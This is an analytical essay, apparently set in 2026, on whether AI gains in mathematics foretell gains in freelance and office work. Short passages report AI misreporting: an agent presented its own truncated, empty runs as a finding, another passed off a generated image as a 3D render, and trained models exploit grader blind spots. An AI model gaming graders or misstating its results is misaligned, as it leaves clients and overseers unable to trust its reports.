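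On these figures, the horizon in computer use would have to grow 40 to 100 times longer to match today's horizon in software, which means doubling 5.3 to 6.6 times. At two doublings a year, that would take 2.7 to 3.3 years. If AI progress sped up to three doublings a year in both, it would take only 1.8 to 2.2 years, so the lag can shrink even if the ratio between the two horizons stays the same.

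This is the best evidence so far that AI progress on one kind of work can trail progress on another by a steady gap, as the preview view requires. However, it compares software with computer use and includes no direct evidence about mathematics. It also covers models from before February 2026, and companies have since worked hard on computer use. In September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task.

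Comparing mathematics with freelance work by how long tasks take people is difficult. Alexander Wei estimates that an Olympiad problem takes the best people about 100 minutes, but when the Center for AI Safety tried to calculate time horizons for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, it found that they don't fit. The method assumes that AI fails more often at tasks that take people longer, whereas success rates on the index stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Current models still can't transcribe some music that a skilled person writes down quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

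The Center for AI Safety expects this may change as models improve. For now, a model that can work on a mathematical problem for weeks may fail at a freelance job that takes an afternoon, and the client can tell little from a job's length about whether the model will fail at it.

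## Whether missing feedback or missing context holds back office work

Missing feedback and missing context are two common explanations for why AI still fails at so much freelance and office work. The feedback explanation is that companies can't grade office work cheaply enough to train models on it as they do on mathematics. The context explanation is that the work depends on local knowledge, memory, colleagues and many different programs, which a model can't reach or doesn't use well.

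If missing feedback is the obstacle, AI should improve quickly at office work once companies build good graders, and its progress in mathematics is an early sign of what good grading can do. But even a perfect grader won't help a model that has never seen the client's emails. If missing context like this is the obstacle, mathematics would be a poor guide, since a mathematical problem comes with nearly everything needed to solve it.

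Suppose a model writes a bad reply to a complaint from an important customer, and somebody then gives it the customer's whole history. If its next reply is still bad, missing context was not the cause. If the reply is good, the model didn't need a better grader. So the most informative tasks supply either context or easy grading, but not both.

Most evidence does not clearly favour one explanation over the other. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes performance outside verifiable fields as "lagging". The feedback explanation predicts this, but so does the context explanation, because work that is hard to verify often depends on local knowledge too.

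### How far AI graders can be trusted

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human judges of its Remote Labor Index with an AI agent. The agent opened the files from the AI being tested and from a human professional in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold on four earlier AI systems until it accepted about 3% of their projects, as the human judges had. They then tried it on two newer models.

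People accepted 15 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects, but the AI judge accepted about 43. For Claude Opus 4.8, people accepted 20 and the judge accepted 45. Even if the judge accepted all 15 of the GPT-5.5 projects that people did, about 28 of its approvals for that model were mistakes. A developer who trained a model on those approvals would mostly reward work that clients would reject.

The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is useful for tracking progress. But ranking models is easier than grading one piece of work. Suppose one model's work is always better than another's, and a judge has a 60% chance of picking it on each project. Over 240 projects, the judge will almost certainly pick the better model more often, despite being wrong about roughly 96 of them.

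Random mistakes like these would slow training down, but systematic ones are worse because the model learns to exploit them. The Center for AI Safety's judge seems to make systematic mistakes, since it scored the newest models far too high. To grade a 3D model properly, the judge has to open the file in the right program, operate the program competently and look at the result as a client would. Current agents are still weak at this, so the judge often misses what the worker got wrong. Good graders are therefore lacking partly because agents aren't skilled enough with software, which is also a cause in the context explanation.

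AI graders do better with documents. The Center for AI Safety reports that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agree with one another. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. But even an imperfect reviewer can improve a draft. The Center for AI Safety found that its reviewing agent improved the results because the agents doing the work overrated it.

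Grading work against written criteria can be easier than judging it as a whole. For a letter advising a tenant, a lawyer might write ten criteria, such as giving the right deadline and citing the clause on repairs. An AI then checks the letter against each one, and the share of criteria met becomes the reward in training. But the model being trained may learn to satisfy the list and neglect everything the lawyer forgot to include.

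Some evidence suggests that this kind of explicit feedback helps. Surge AI's model, for example, improved at new office tasks after training with automatic checks. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow templates supplied by professionals, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI also says that Astra passes more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2 on Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test in which the work must meet every requirement in a detailed brief. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that training on written criteria caused the higher pass rate. Templates also supply both context and a standard for grading, so their success would fit both explanations.

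### Epoch's attempts to automate its own work

In February 2026, AI agents failed at all three tasks that Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave them, and his account suggests a different cause for each failure.

When Claude tried to rebuild the web page for an economic model, it had the research paper and the original page, so it didn't lack context. It could also have checked its work by comparing its numbers with the official ones. The economic model has over forty parameters and is awkward to solve, and Ho guessed that a person familiar with it would need several days. The task may simply have been too hard for Claude at the time.

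Claude's first draft of the article, about a forecasting survey, had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. Ho gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds, and the revisions fixed some problems but introduced others. He thought weak data analysis and ignorance of his preferences had held Claude back more than its prose had. But he expected AI companies to improve writing slowly, because they find its quality hard to measure. Claude's failure gives some support to both the missing-context and the missing-feedback explanations.

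Copying a finished article onto two websites takes Ho about two hours. When Claude tried, it clicked on a menu and then reported that nothing had opened, although Ho could see that it had. Later it began reading the article one screenshot at a time. The agents couldn't operate the software. Grading wasn't the difficulty, since anyone can check whether a copied article matches the original.

Epoch's October test was larger. According to Epoch AI, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

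The leading models' average score of 65% doesn't mean that AI went from 0% to 65% in eight months, because the two scores use different standards. Ho counted only results he could use. By that standard, the October score would also have been zero, since Hong and colleagues say a person who submitted the October work would have had every piece rejected or sent back. The clearest sign of progress is that Epoch has already partly handed over basic chart-making to AI. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may have met the easier requirements first, so the remaining 35% could take longer than the first 65%.

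GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Knowing more about Epoch would not have helped, because Astra's own results contained the evidence of its mistake. A program can easily count empty answers, so a developer could train models to notice this error, but training them to notice every error of this kind would be much harder.

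Claude Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design also fits the feedback explanation. The model had many examples of Epoch's style, but its chart held too much information to communicate well, while the human designer made a simple one. Missing context may also have contributed, because a designer who has heard colleagues criticise dozens of charts knows more about the house style than the finished examples show.

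The best models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. All the tasks came from the same organisation, and the models had a similar amount of context for each. This contrast is some of the best evidence that feedback matters, although open-ended tasks may also depend more on knowledge that nobody has written down.

Models also lack feedback while they work. Lean immediately rejects a wrong step in a proof, but an office agent may get no signal that a chart is cluttered or an experiment is broken. Epoch AI answers "Not yet" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research, and adds "but it will claim otherwise". TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can need substantial correction.

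### Context without a grader, and a grader without context

GDPval tasks come with the context they require, but a program can't easily grade the results. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported in October 2025 that Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat professionals on much of the work of editors. The best GDPval score has since passed 85%. Models can therefore reach a professional standard on many hard-to-grade tasks when they have all the context they need.

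APEX-Agents has the opposite combination. Its tasks are easy to grade, but the agent has to find the relevant facts among the spreadsheets, emails and chat messages of one of 33 simulated workplaces. According to TechInformed, the best agent succeeded at 24% of the tasks on its first try when Mercor introduced the test. The best model had scored 67% on an earlier Mercor test that needed no tools. The two tests contain different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the search for information, but Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, called that search the biggest cause of failure.

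Repeated attempts helped less than we might expect. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of eight would succeed 89% of the time. The best agents reached only 40%, so they were failing repeatedly at many of the same tasks. Even a perfect grader that picked the best of eight attempts would have left most tasks undone.

That is weaker support for the context explanation than it might seem, because the best score on APEX-Agents had risen to 75.5% by September. Mercor had published the tasks, and TechInformed points out that this gives AI companies an incentive to train for the test. Agents seem to have learned to navigate a messy set of files fairly quickly once companies could measure whether they had succeeded. If so, missing context can also be a training problem.

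AI models still struggle with larger, messier projects. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks and spreads the information over thousands of files, including chat threads and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5, the best model, met every criterion on only 3% of the benchmark's 91 tasks. Requiring a model to meet every criterion makes that figure look especially bad, but on 31 of the tasks no model met even half of them. AA-Briefcase also has written criteria, so the lack of a grading standard can't fully explain these failures.

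Models can now find a lot of context themselves if it exists in files. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a games console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions, so the model read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard and wrote six games. When he asked it to start a business, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. Neither task required knowledge that exists only in people's heads, such as which director has to hear about a problem before the meeting.

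An employee also learns from doing the job. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July experiment that the organization designed to test whether frontier models learn from their mistakes. The models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times and scored far below expert players, with little evidence that they learned. A game shows players how well they did, so the models had feedback but couldn't use it to play better.

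New models, on the other hand, can be much better than their predecessors. In October, Epoch AI reported that in six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat the video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. The game requires long stretches of play and accurate clicking, so the improvement is also evidence of progress in using graphical software. At the hardest difficulty, the best model won 20% of runs, compared with an estimated 85% for top players. If models improve mainly from one release to the next, an employer who corrects a model may have to repeat the correction a month later.

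OpenAI's records of its own agents are harder to explain by missing feedback alone. TechRadar reports that between August and October the agents had an estimated success rate of 69% on communication tasks, 58% on analysis and 43% on building research infrastructure. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. A program can test software much more easily than it can test a message to colleagues, so if feedback alone explained the results, the agents should have done better at building software than at communication.

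These rates don't allow a fair comparison between kinds of work, because a useful message may have to meet a much lower standard than reliable software. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. But the figures show that work that is easy to test can still be hard to do.

### A floor plan, failure by failure

One project in the Remote Labor Index shows how the causes can combine. The client supplies a scanned floor plan from a property register, site photographs and measurements, and asks for a clean plan with dimensions, some options for arranging the furniture, and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. A professional reads the measurements, draws the plan, builds a 3D model of the room and produces the pictures, or renders, from that model.

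GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had made with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 produced more accurate plans and more detailed models. Fable's were the best, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept them as finished work.

| Failure | Missing feedback? | Missing context? |
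|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate floor plan | Partly. A program could compare many of the dimensions with the client's measurements, so a developer could train on this. | No. The client supplied the measurements. |
| Malformed 3D model | Partly. Checking the geometry requires someone or something that can use 3D software. | Only in the sense that the model uses the software badly. |
| Faked render | Yes. A judge that looks only at the picture would reward the fake. | No. |
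| Design below professional quality | Yes. Taste is hard to grade. | Possibly. A designer could ask what the client likes. |

Missing local knowledge explains very little here. Brand and Burnham note that the index gives the AI all the information it needs, which is realistic for freelance work. The main problems are the AI's weak visual and software skills and the difficulty of judging the result.

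The earlier failures in the index were often simpler. The Daily Beast reported that AI produced poor-quality work in half of the projects and failed to complete a third. In The Washington Post (2026), the researcher Jason Hausenloy called many of the failures "prosaic", and nearly one in five had basic technical problems such as corrupt files. A program can detect a corrupt file, so developers could easily train models to avoid that failure, but poor quality is harder to fix.

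Hausenloy blamed weak visual understanding and a lack of long-term memory. The first explanation fits the floor plan well. Memory seems less important on this index, since each project is separate and the agent doesn't have to remember a client's comments from last month. It would matter much more to an architect's assistant who worked for the same clients all year. Speaking to Tech Brew (2025), Bing Liu, director of research at Scale AI, instead blamed complicated tools, ambiguous briefs and long tasks. Better grading could help with all three, but sometimes the only way to resolve an ambiguous brief is to ask the client.

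None of the main work benchmarks can show how much missing context would hold AI back in a whole job, and they probably understate its importance. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, the AI receives one set of instructions and returns one set of results, with no conversation in between. The tasks also leave out most of a company's policies, processes and strategy.

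For self-contained commissions, the evidence suggests that missing feedback and weak use of software hold AI back more than missing local knowledge does. Progress in mathematics may be a useful early sign for this kind of work, especially where developers can build a reliable check. For whole jobs, the evidence doesn't show whether missing feedback or missing context is the main obstacle. The results on long projects and learning from experience suggest that better graders alone would not be enough, and success in mathematics gives little indication of when AI will be able to handle long projects or learn from experience.

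## What has happened to jobs, starting with mathematicians

If solving hard problems were enough to automate a job, mathematicians would be among the first to lose theirs. AI has proved theorems that they could not, and universities hire them largely for the theorems they prove. But their employment changes slowly. American departments usually advertise in the autumn for posts that start the following summer, and professors with tenure can stay until they retire. Most of AI's best-known results came after April 2026, so even a department that stopped hiring in response would have almost the same staff that December. For now, mathematicians' expectations are more informative than their employment figures, and those expectations vary widely.

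### Whether proofs are the job

Jacob Tsimerman, who thinks AI will soon be far better than people at professional mathematics, said at a press conference in July that he doesn't think the profession will "exist the way it exists right now". He had just won a Fields Medal and announced at the same press conference that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who also won a Fields Medal, expects AI to help mathematicians instead of replacing them. He thinks people will come up with the theories while AI works out the technical details, and that mathematicians will count more of their work as technical detail as AI improves. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the congress where the medals were awarded, and many held views close to Deng's.

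When earlier machines took over some of their work, mathematicians moved on to other problems. Jordan Ellenberg pointed out in his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong* that some calculations once counted as research but became mere computation when a laptop could do them. Mathematicians can keep moving on only while there is something left that people do better. Deng suggests that this could be building new theory. In August, Schneier agreed that AI was weak at this, though he guessed that this would change "sooner rather than later". Tsimerman is more skeptical, pointing out that people used to say that a model that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that a model that could win contests would never do research.

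Other mathematicians say theorems were never the goal. Bill Thurston, a Fields medallist who died in 2012, wrote: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." David Bessis quotes him in *The fall of the theorem economy* and illustrates the distinction with one of his own papers. The hard part of that paper was finding the right definitions, which made the main theorem easy to state and prove. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but he used one of its definitions to settle a classical conjecture, and that result made his reputation.

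Bessis thinks this arrangement worked because nobody could settle a big conjecture without a new idea, so a hiring committee could count theorems and trust that understanding came with them. Nobody has read the Riemann proof, and a mathematician could now use AI to publish an impressive theorem without understanding it. Bessis writes in a subtitle that AI could "destroy mathematics and barely touch it", meaning that the work of understanding would remain, but the theorems that universities had used to decide whom to pay for it would have become easy to produce.

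Other employers have the same problem. A consultancy might promote analysts for the reports they write, though its clients mostly value having someone who knows their business. If AI can write the reports, the clients still need that knowledge, but the firm has to find another way to recognise it and charge for it, which it may decide not to do.

Terence Tao is more hopeful, and titled a September post "We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians". In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he warns that proofs could go from scarce to overabundant, with results arriving faster than people can review them. Mathematicians would then have to decide which results matter, how to present them and what research should aim for. If one person needed a month to understand and rewrite each of the roughly 700 results that OpenAI released in October,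 the job would take 58 years. But the need for this work doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) give reasons to think that somebody will still employ mathematicians. They expect society to want people who can choose questions, interpret AI's results and apply mathematics, including to AI safety. They also observe that universities change slowly, that students still want human teachers, and that donors have endowed many posts with money universities generally can't spend on anything else.

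The last three reasons would keep mathematicians employed even if AI did all their research better than they do. Steady employment among mathematicians would therefore be poor evidence that AI had failed to automate research.

Government funding is less secure. Two people Understanding AI interviewed mentioned a White House report that argues for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and uses AI in mathematics as a case study. Mathematicians could lose their grants because officials believe AI can replace them, even if it can't.

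### What young mathematicians expect

Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers have the most to lose, because they don't yet have permanent jobs. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 of them between September 17 and October 8. About 85% were graduate students, and most were based in the United States. The table combines the figures from the survey's charts, as reported by The Algorithmic Bridge and Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?*

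| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Eighty-six respondents would be very unhappy if AI solved a problem they had been working on, and 6 would be very happy. According to Aaj Tak, 69% fear that research funding will move from universities to AI companies.

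We can't tell from the survey what young mathematicians in general think. The three organisers, mathematicians at MIT, sent an online form to colleagues, who passed it on through mailing lists and group chats. Worried people were probably more likely to fill it in. If 1,000 people received the form, and none of those who ignored it had become less likely to stay, the true share of recipients who had become less likely to stay would be 19% instead of 70%. Brandenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey is not rigorous data collection and that their own opinions may have affected it.

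The question about staying also measured only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 95% to 90% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. And some graduate students become more pessimistic about academic careers every year, as they learn how few posts there are. Asking young historians the same questions would have given some idea of how much of the pessimism is about AI.

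Almost everyone replied to the survey before OpenAI's October release, and all replied before the Riemann proof, so opinion has probably become more pessimistic since. The respondents reported expectations, not job losses, and those expectations varied. One thought it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, because more would be needed to keep up with it. The Algorithmic Bridge goes much further than these answers and treats the survey as a "prognosis for everything else".

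Another respondent imagined an administrator choosing between spending $2,000 on AI for a professor and hiring a postdoctoral researcher at $40,000 a year. The economist Pascual Restrepo has studied the extreme case in which AI can do all human work. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he finds that wages then become tied to the cost of the computing power that would do the same job. If $2,000 of computing replaced everything a postdoctoral researcher does, universities would have little reason to pay one much more than that. But researchers also teach, advise students and become the next generation of professors, and spending on AI does not replace those roles.

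The damage may appear first in training. One respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation that an older student had handed over. AI could easily do that calculation now, but the respondent would have missed the project and the mentor who came with it. *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S* (2026), a RAND dissertation, draws on interviews with medical coders, who translate patients' records into standard codes, and shows the same thing happening in hospitals. AI now does the simpler cases on which new coders used to learn. A profession can lose this kind of work for years before it runs short of experienced people, and its employment figures will look healthy in the meantime.

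### Programmers

Programming is a better test than mathematics of what happens when AI becomes good at checkable work, because far more people want to buy software than theorems. Almost all companies would like better software, so demand could grow enough to protect programmers' jobs.

AI has increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. In a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. An MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, described the study in September 2026.

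This can happen because speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the rest, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast and this produces 1.3 times as many releases, then writing code was about 36% of the work behind each release. The rest might be deciding what to build, reviewing the code and getting other people to agree to the change. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. This is a generous reading, because some of the extra activity may be code that nobody needed.

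The result for downloads suggests a further limit: users have limited time to try new programs, and AI doesn't give them more. If total downloads stay the same while the number of releases rises by 30%, each release gets 23% fewer downloads on average.

Experienced freelance programmers were doing reasonably well in the middle of 2025. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports data from the freelance marketplace Upwork on people whose work was at least a quarter coding. They earned 11% more for the same jobs than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Demand for repetitive coding had dipped, but clients still wanted experienced developers for complex projects. American consumer prices rose by about 8% over that period, so if Upwork did not adjust for inflation, the real gain was small. These figures also predate the coding agents of 2026, which can do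 much more than the tools of mid-2025.

### Freelancers

Freelance work should show the effects of AI early. Clients can stop buying it without laying anyone off, and each job comes with a written description that they could give to a model instead.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA studied 49,610 freelancers on Upwork, who completed about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings also became about 8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to have begun treating freelancers as more interchangeable, perhaps because a cheap one with ChatGPT can now produce work close to what an expensive one used to produce.

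This fall in demand came before AI had mastered freelance work or mathematics. In February 2026, a month before the study's data end, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still only 4%. But clients can replace some freelance work without an agent that can finish a whole project. A shop owner who used to pay for product descriptions, for example, can write them with a chatbot in an afternoon. Most of the period also came before AI had solved any important open problem in mathematics, so a breakthrough there would have come too late to serve as a warning for these freelancers.

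AI has since become much better at whole projects. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% on the index by November 10, up from the July record of 15.8%. Upwork had already lowered its revenue forecast for the year before that model came out. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* (2026) reports a cut from $760–790 million to $730–750 million, or about 4.5% at the midpoint. Upwork said it was assuming faster AI-related automation. It also assumed that the labour market would not improve, and changes to Google search were bringing it fewer new clients, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the cut is due to AI.

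Upwork (2026) was more positive in a July press release, announcing that skilled freelancing was accelerating and that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't. The higher pay may partly reflect who takes up AI work, since people with valuable skills could have earned more anyway. Upwork also reported that contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Together, these figures imply that total earnings from this work rose by about 65%.

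On November 10, OpenAI and Upwork published *Work at the Frontier*, a study which found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit if people believe that AI creates work for freelancers. Larger average budgets would not prove that it does, because the average can rise when small jobs disappear. If a client who usually posts five jobs at $100 and five at $1,000 starts doing the small ones with ChatGPT, the average budget rises from $550 to $1,000, but the client spends $500 less on freelancers.

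Official statistics are not much easier to interpret. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the number of young self-employed people in creative and language work in the Netherlands fell from 13,000 to 11,000. The fall could be an effect of AI, but the Dutch government had also begun to enforce its rules against disguised employment more strictly, which reduced self-employment in general. The Dutch statistics office does not say whether AI played a part.

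### Firms, hiring and revenue

Businesses are adopting AI steadily but not very fast. The share of US firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach 50%. But this measure counts a small bakery as much as a bank, and managers may not know what their staff use. Among the young mathematicians who had an AI subscription, for example, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves.

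Large companies have gone further, with little visible effect on their profits. McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Stanford economist Nick Bloom, who advises Upwork, and his colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, most of whom reported little measurable impact. A yes-or-no question about profit can't show whether a company's gains have grown from small to large. Still, if agents were already transforming these businesses, more of them should have reported an effect.

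Robin Hanson's claim in November that AI companies' revenue had plateaued does not fit the available figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it at over $40 billion by August 2026, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that it was close to $70 billion, which is a suspiciously large jump in six weeks. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. These figures don't rule out a plateau that began in October, but it would have lasted only a month or two when Hanson made his claim.

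Rapid revenue growth shows that customers want AI, but not that AI has made them more productive, since companies also buy technology in the hope of future gains. The two companies' combined revenue is only about 0.1% of world output, so it could grow several times over and still be a small part of the economy.

The clearest sign of AI's effect on employment is among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

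Critics of this interpretation point out that prospects in exposed occupations began to worsen months before ChatGPT came out. *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026) describes a January working paper that combined American unemployment-insurance records with career histories from online profiles. The paper found that the risk of unemployment in these occupations began to rise in early 2022, and that graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier ones to enter them. The researchers suggest that broader economic changes were already hurting the industries that use the most technology.

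If the gap for young workers had opened at the start of 2022 and grown by one percentage point a quarter, it would have reached almost 19 points by August 2026 without any change of pace when ChatGPT appeared. It would be wrong to attribute all 19 points to AI, because at least the first few would have come before ChatGPT. But an economic shock in 2022 is a less convincing explanation for a gap that remains more than four years later, so AI may well have replaced it as a cause. The working paper does not rule this out. It also found that after ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses had been more exposed to AI earned more in their first jobs and found them sooner, which is hard to reconcile with AI simply replacing workers.

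Data covering a longer period don't settle the matter either. The RAND dissertation found that between 2005 and 2023, employment grew faster in occupations more exposed to AI. Nearly all of those years came before modern language models, so the result gives little reason to expect that exposed occupations will continue to do well.

Interviews with companies suggest why young people might suffer while overall employment barely changes. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) describes 66 interviews that three economists at Anthropic conducted at 58 American companies, all of them Anthropic customers. Only two had laid somebody off because automation eliminated their role. Ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it. But two-thirds said they were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut contractors, including programmers, lawyers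 and customer-service staff, and one financial company had dropped well over a hundred overseas contractors.

The sample is not representative, and managers can't really know how many people they would have hired without AI. But a small change in staffing can have a large effect on applicants. If 15 of a company's 100 employees leave each year and it replaces only ten of them, its staff shrinks by 5% without any layoffs, but it has a third fewer openings. People looking for their first job feel almost all of this, and layoff statistics would not show it.

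### Why results come later than ability

Somebody usually has to check AI's work before anyone can use it. A lawyer who signs a contract drafted by AI is responsible for its mistakes, however good the model is, so she has to read it, and reading it carefully may take nearly as long as writing it. Axios reported in 2025 that clients on Upwork trusted people, working alone or with AI, more than AI by itself, and that the difference was growing. Trust in AI may have grown since then as the models improved.

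Companies also have to reorganise, and their employees don't always help. Managers told Anthropic in interviews that automation ordered from above often stalls, because it depends on experts who are reluctant to build their own replacement. Some of the software they had bought was obsolete within months. One manager complained that his staff used the ten hours a week that AI saved them to walk their dogs, a benefit to the staff that won't show up in measures of output. The companies that did best had changed the work itself, for example by having programmers also help to design products and talk to customers.

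Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that this kind of change will take decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and the slow process of people and institutions learning to use them. Electric motors did little for factories at first because owners put them where the steam engine had been. The large gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around electricity, which took decades. If AI is similar, a breakthrough in mathematics speeds up only the first of these stages, and the last determines when the economy changes.

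The usual reply, which one of Hanson's readers made about programmers' wages, is that companies have had capable agents for only about a year. We would expect to see no large effects by December 2026 whether those effects were two years away or twenty, so their absence can't refute predictions of rapid change. But the longer the models stay this capable without large effects, the stronger the evidence for Narayanan's position becomes.

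The comparison with electricity may also make the change look slower than it will be. A factory owner had to pay for new machines and often a new building, while a company can start using a new model on the day it comes out. New companies don't even have to reorganise. Six of the AI start-ups in Anthropic's interviews estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many employees. Founders of AI companies have reason to exaggerate this. But if the true figure is even half that, office work could change mainly because new firms take customers from old ones, long before the old ones have worked out how to use AI.

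## Tests that would tell the views apart

Employment figures may take years to show which of the three views is right, because demand, regulation and the state of the economy also affect them. Researchers could learn more from five tests of the models themselves. The table shows what each view predicts.

| Test | Mathematics previews other work | Mathematics leads because it is easy to check | Mathematics matters through AI research |
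|---|---|---|---|
| Train a large model with and without mathematics | The copy with mathematics is clearly better at most paid work | It is better mainly at checkable work, such as programming | It is better at AI research but not much better at office work |
| Add a mathematics score to a forecast that already uses general capability | Forecasts improve for most office work | Forecasts improve only for checkable work | Forecasts hardly improve, and the pace of AI research is a better guide |
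| Compare office tasks that are easy and hard to check, with equal context | Both improve at about the same rate | The easily checked tasks improve much faster | The easily checked tasks improve first, then both speed up |
| Compare lags across occupations | Short and similar | Longer where checking costs more | Long at first, then shrinking together |
| Watch office work after AI research speeds up | No particular change of pace | Faster gains only in checkable work | Faster gains in many kinds of work, including messy work |

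### Training with and without mathematics

The transfer experiments so far used fairly small models and scored them mostly on exam-style questions. A better experiment would be to train two copies of a frontier model with the same computing power, leave mathematics out of one copy's training, and give both the same freelance projects.

Deciding what should replace the mathematics is hard. If nothing replaces it, the second copy gets less training and will probably be worse at everything. If programming problems replace it, both copies practise careful reasoning with automatic checks, so the experiment may find no difference even if mathematics helps. A third copy, trained on ordinary professional documents instead, would help separate these cases.

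The difference also has to be large enough to notice. Suppose the copy trained on mathematics completes 111 of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index and the other completes 96. Only the projects where they differ matter. If the first copy alone succeeds at 30 and the second alone at 15, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. A six-point advantage would therefore only just stand out. (These numbers are invented.)

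No AI company appears to have published such an experiment on a frontier model. Outsiders can't afford one, and the companies have commercial reasons to keep their training data secret. If the two copies did equally well at office work, that would count against the preview view but be consistent with the other two.

### Whether a mathematics score adds anything

Better models tend to be better at both mathematics and office work, so a mathematics score may add nothing to a forecast that already uses a general capability score. To test this, a forecaster can use general capability to predict each model's mathematics score and its later score on office work. The mathematics score adds information if models that score higher than predicted in mathematics also tend to score higher than predicted on office work.

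The table shows an invented data set of five models with two possible sets of work scores. Surprises are in brackets.

| Model | General capability | Mathematics | Work, positive result | Work, negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 38 (−2) | 9 (−1) | 14 (+4) |
| B | 145 | 54 (+4) | 25 (+5) | 18 (−2) |
| C | 150 | 60 (0) | 28 (−2) | 26 (−4) |
| D | 155 | 66 (−4) | 33 (−7) | 38 (−2) |
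| E | 160 | 82 (+2) | 55 (+5) | 54 (+4) |

The predictions come from the straight lines that best fit the data. Each extra point of capability raises the expected score by two points in both mathematics and work. For example, a model with a capability of 150 should score 60 in mathematics and 30 in work.

The ordinary correlation between mathematics and work is very high in both cases, at 0.99 in the positive case and 0.95 in the negative case. The correlation between the surprises distinguishes the two cases clearly, at 0.93 in the positive case and exactly zero in the negative case.

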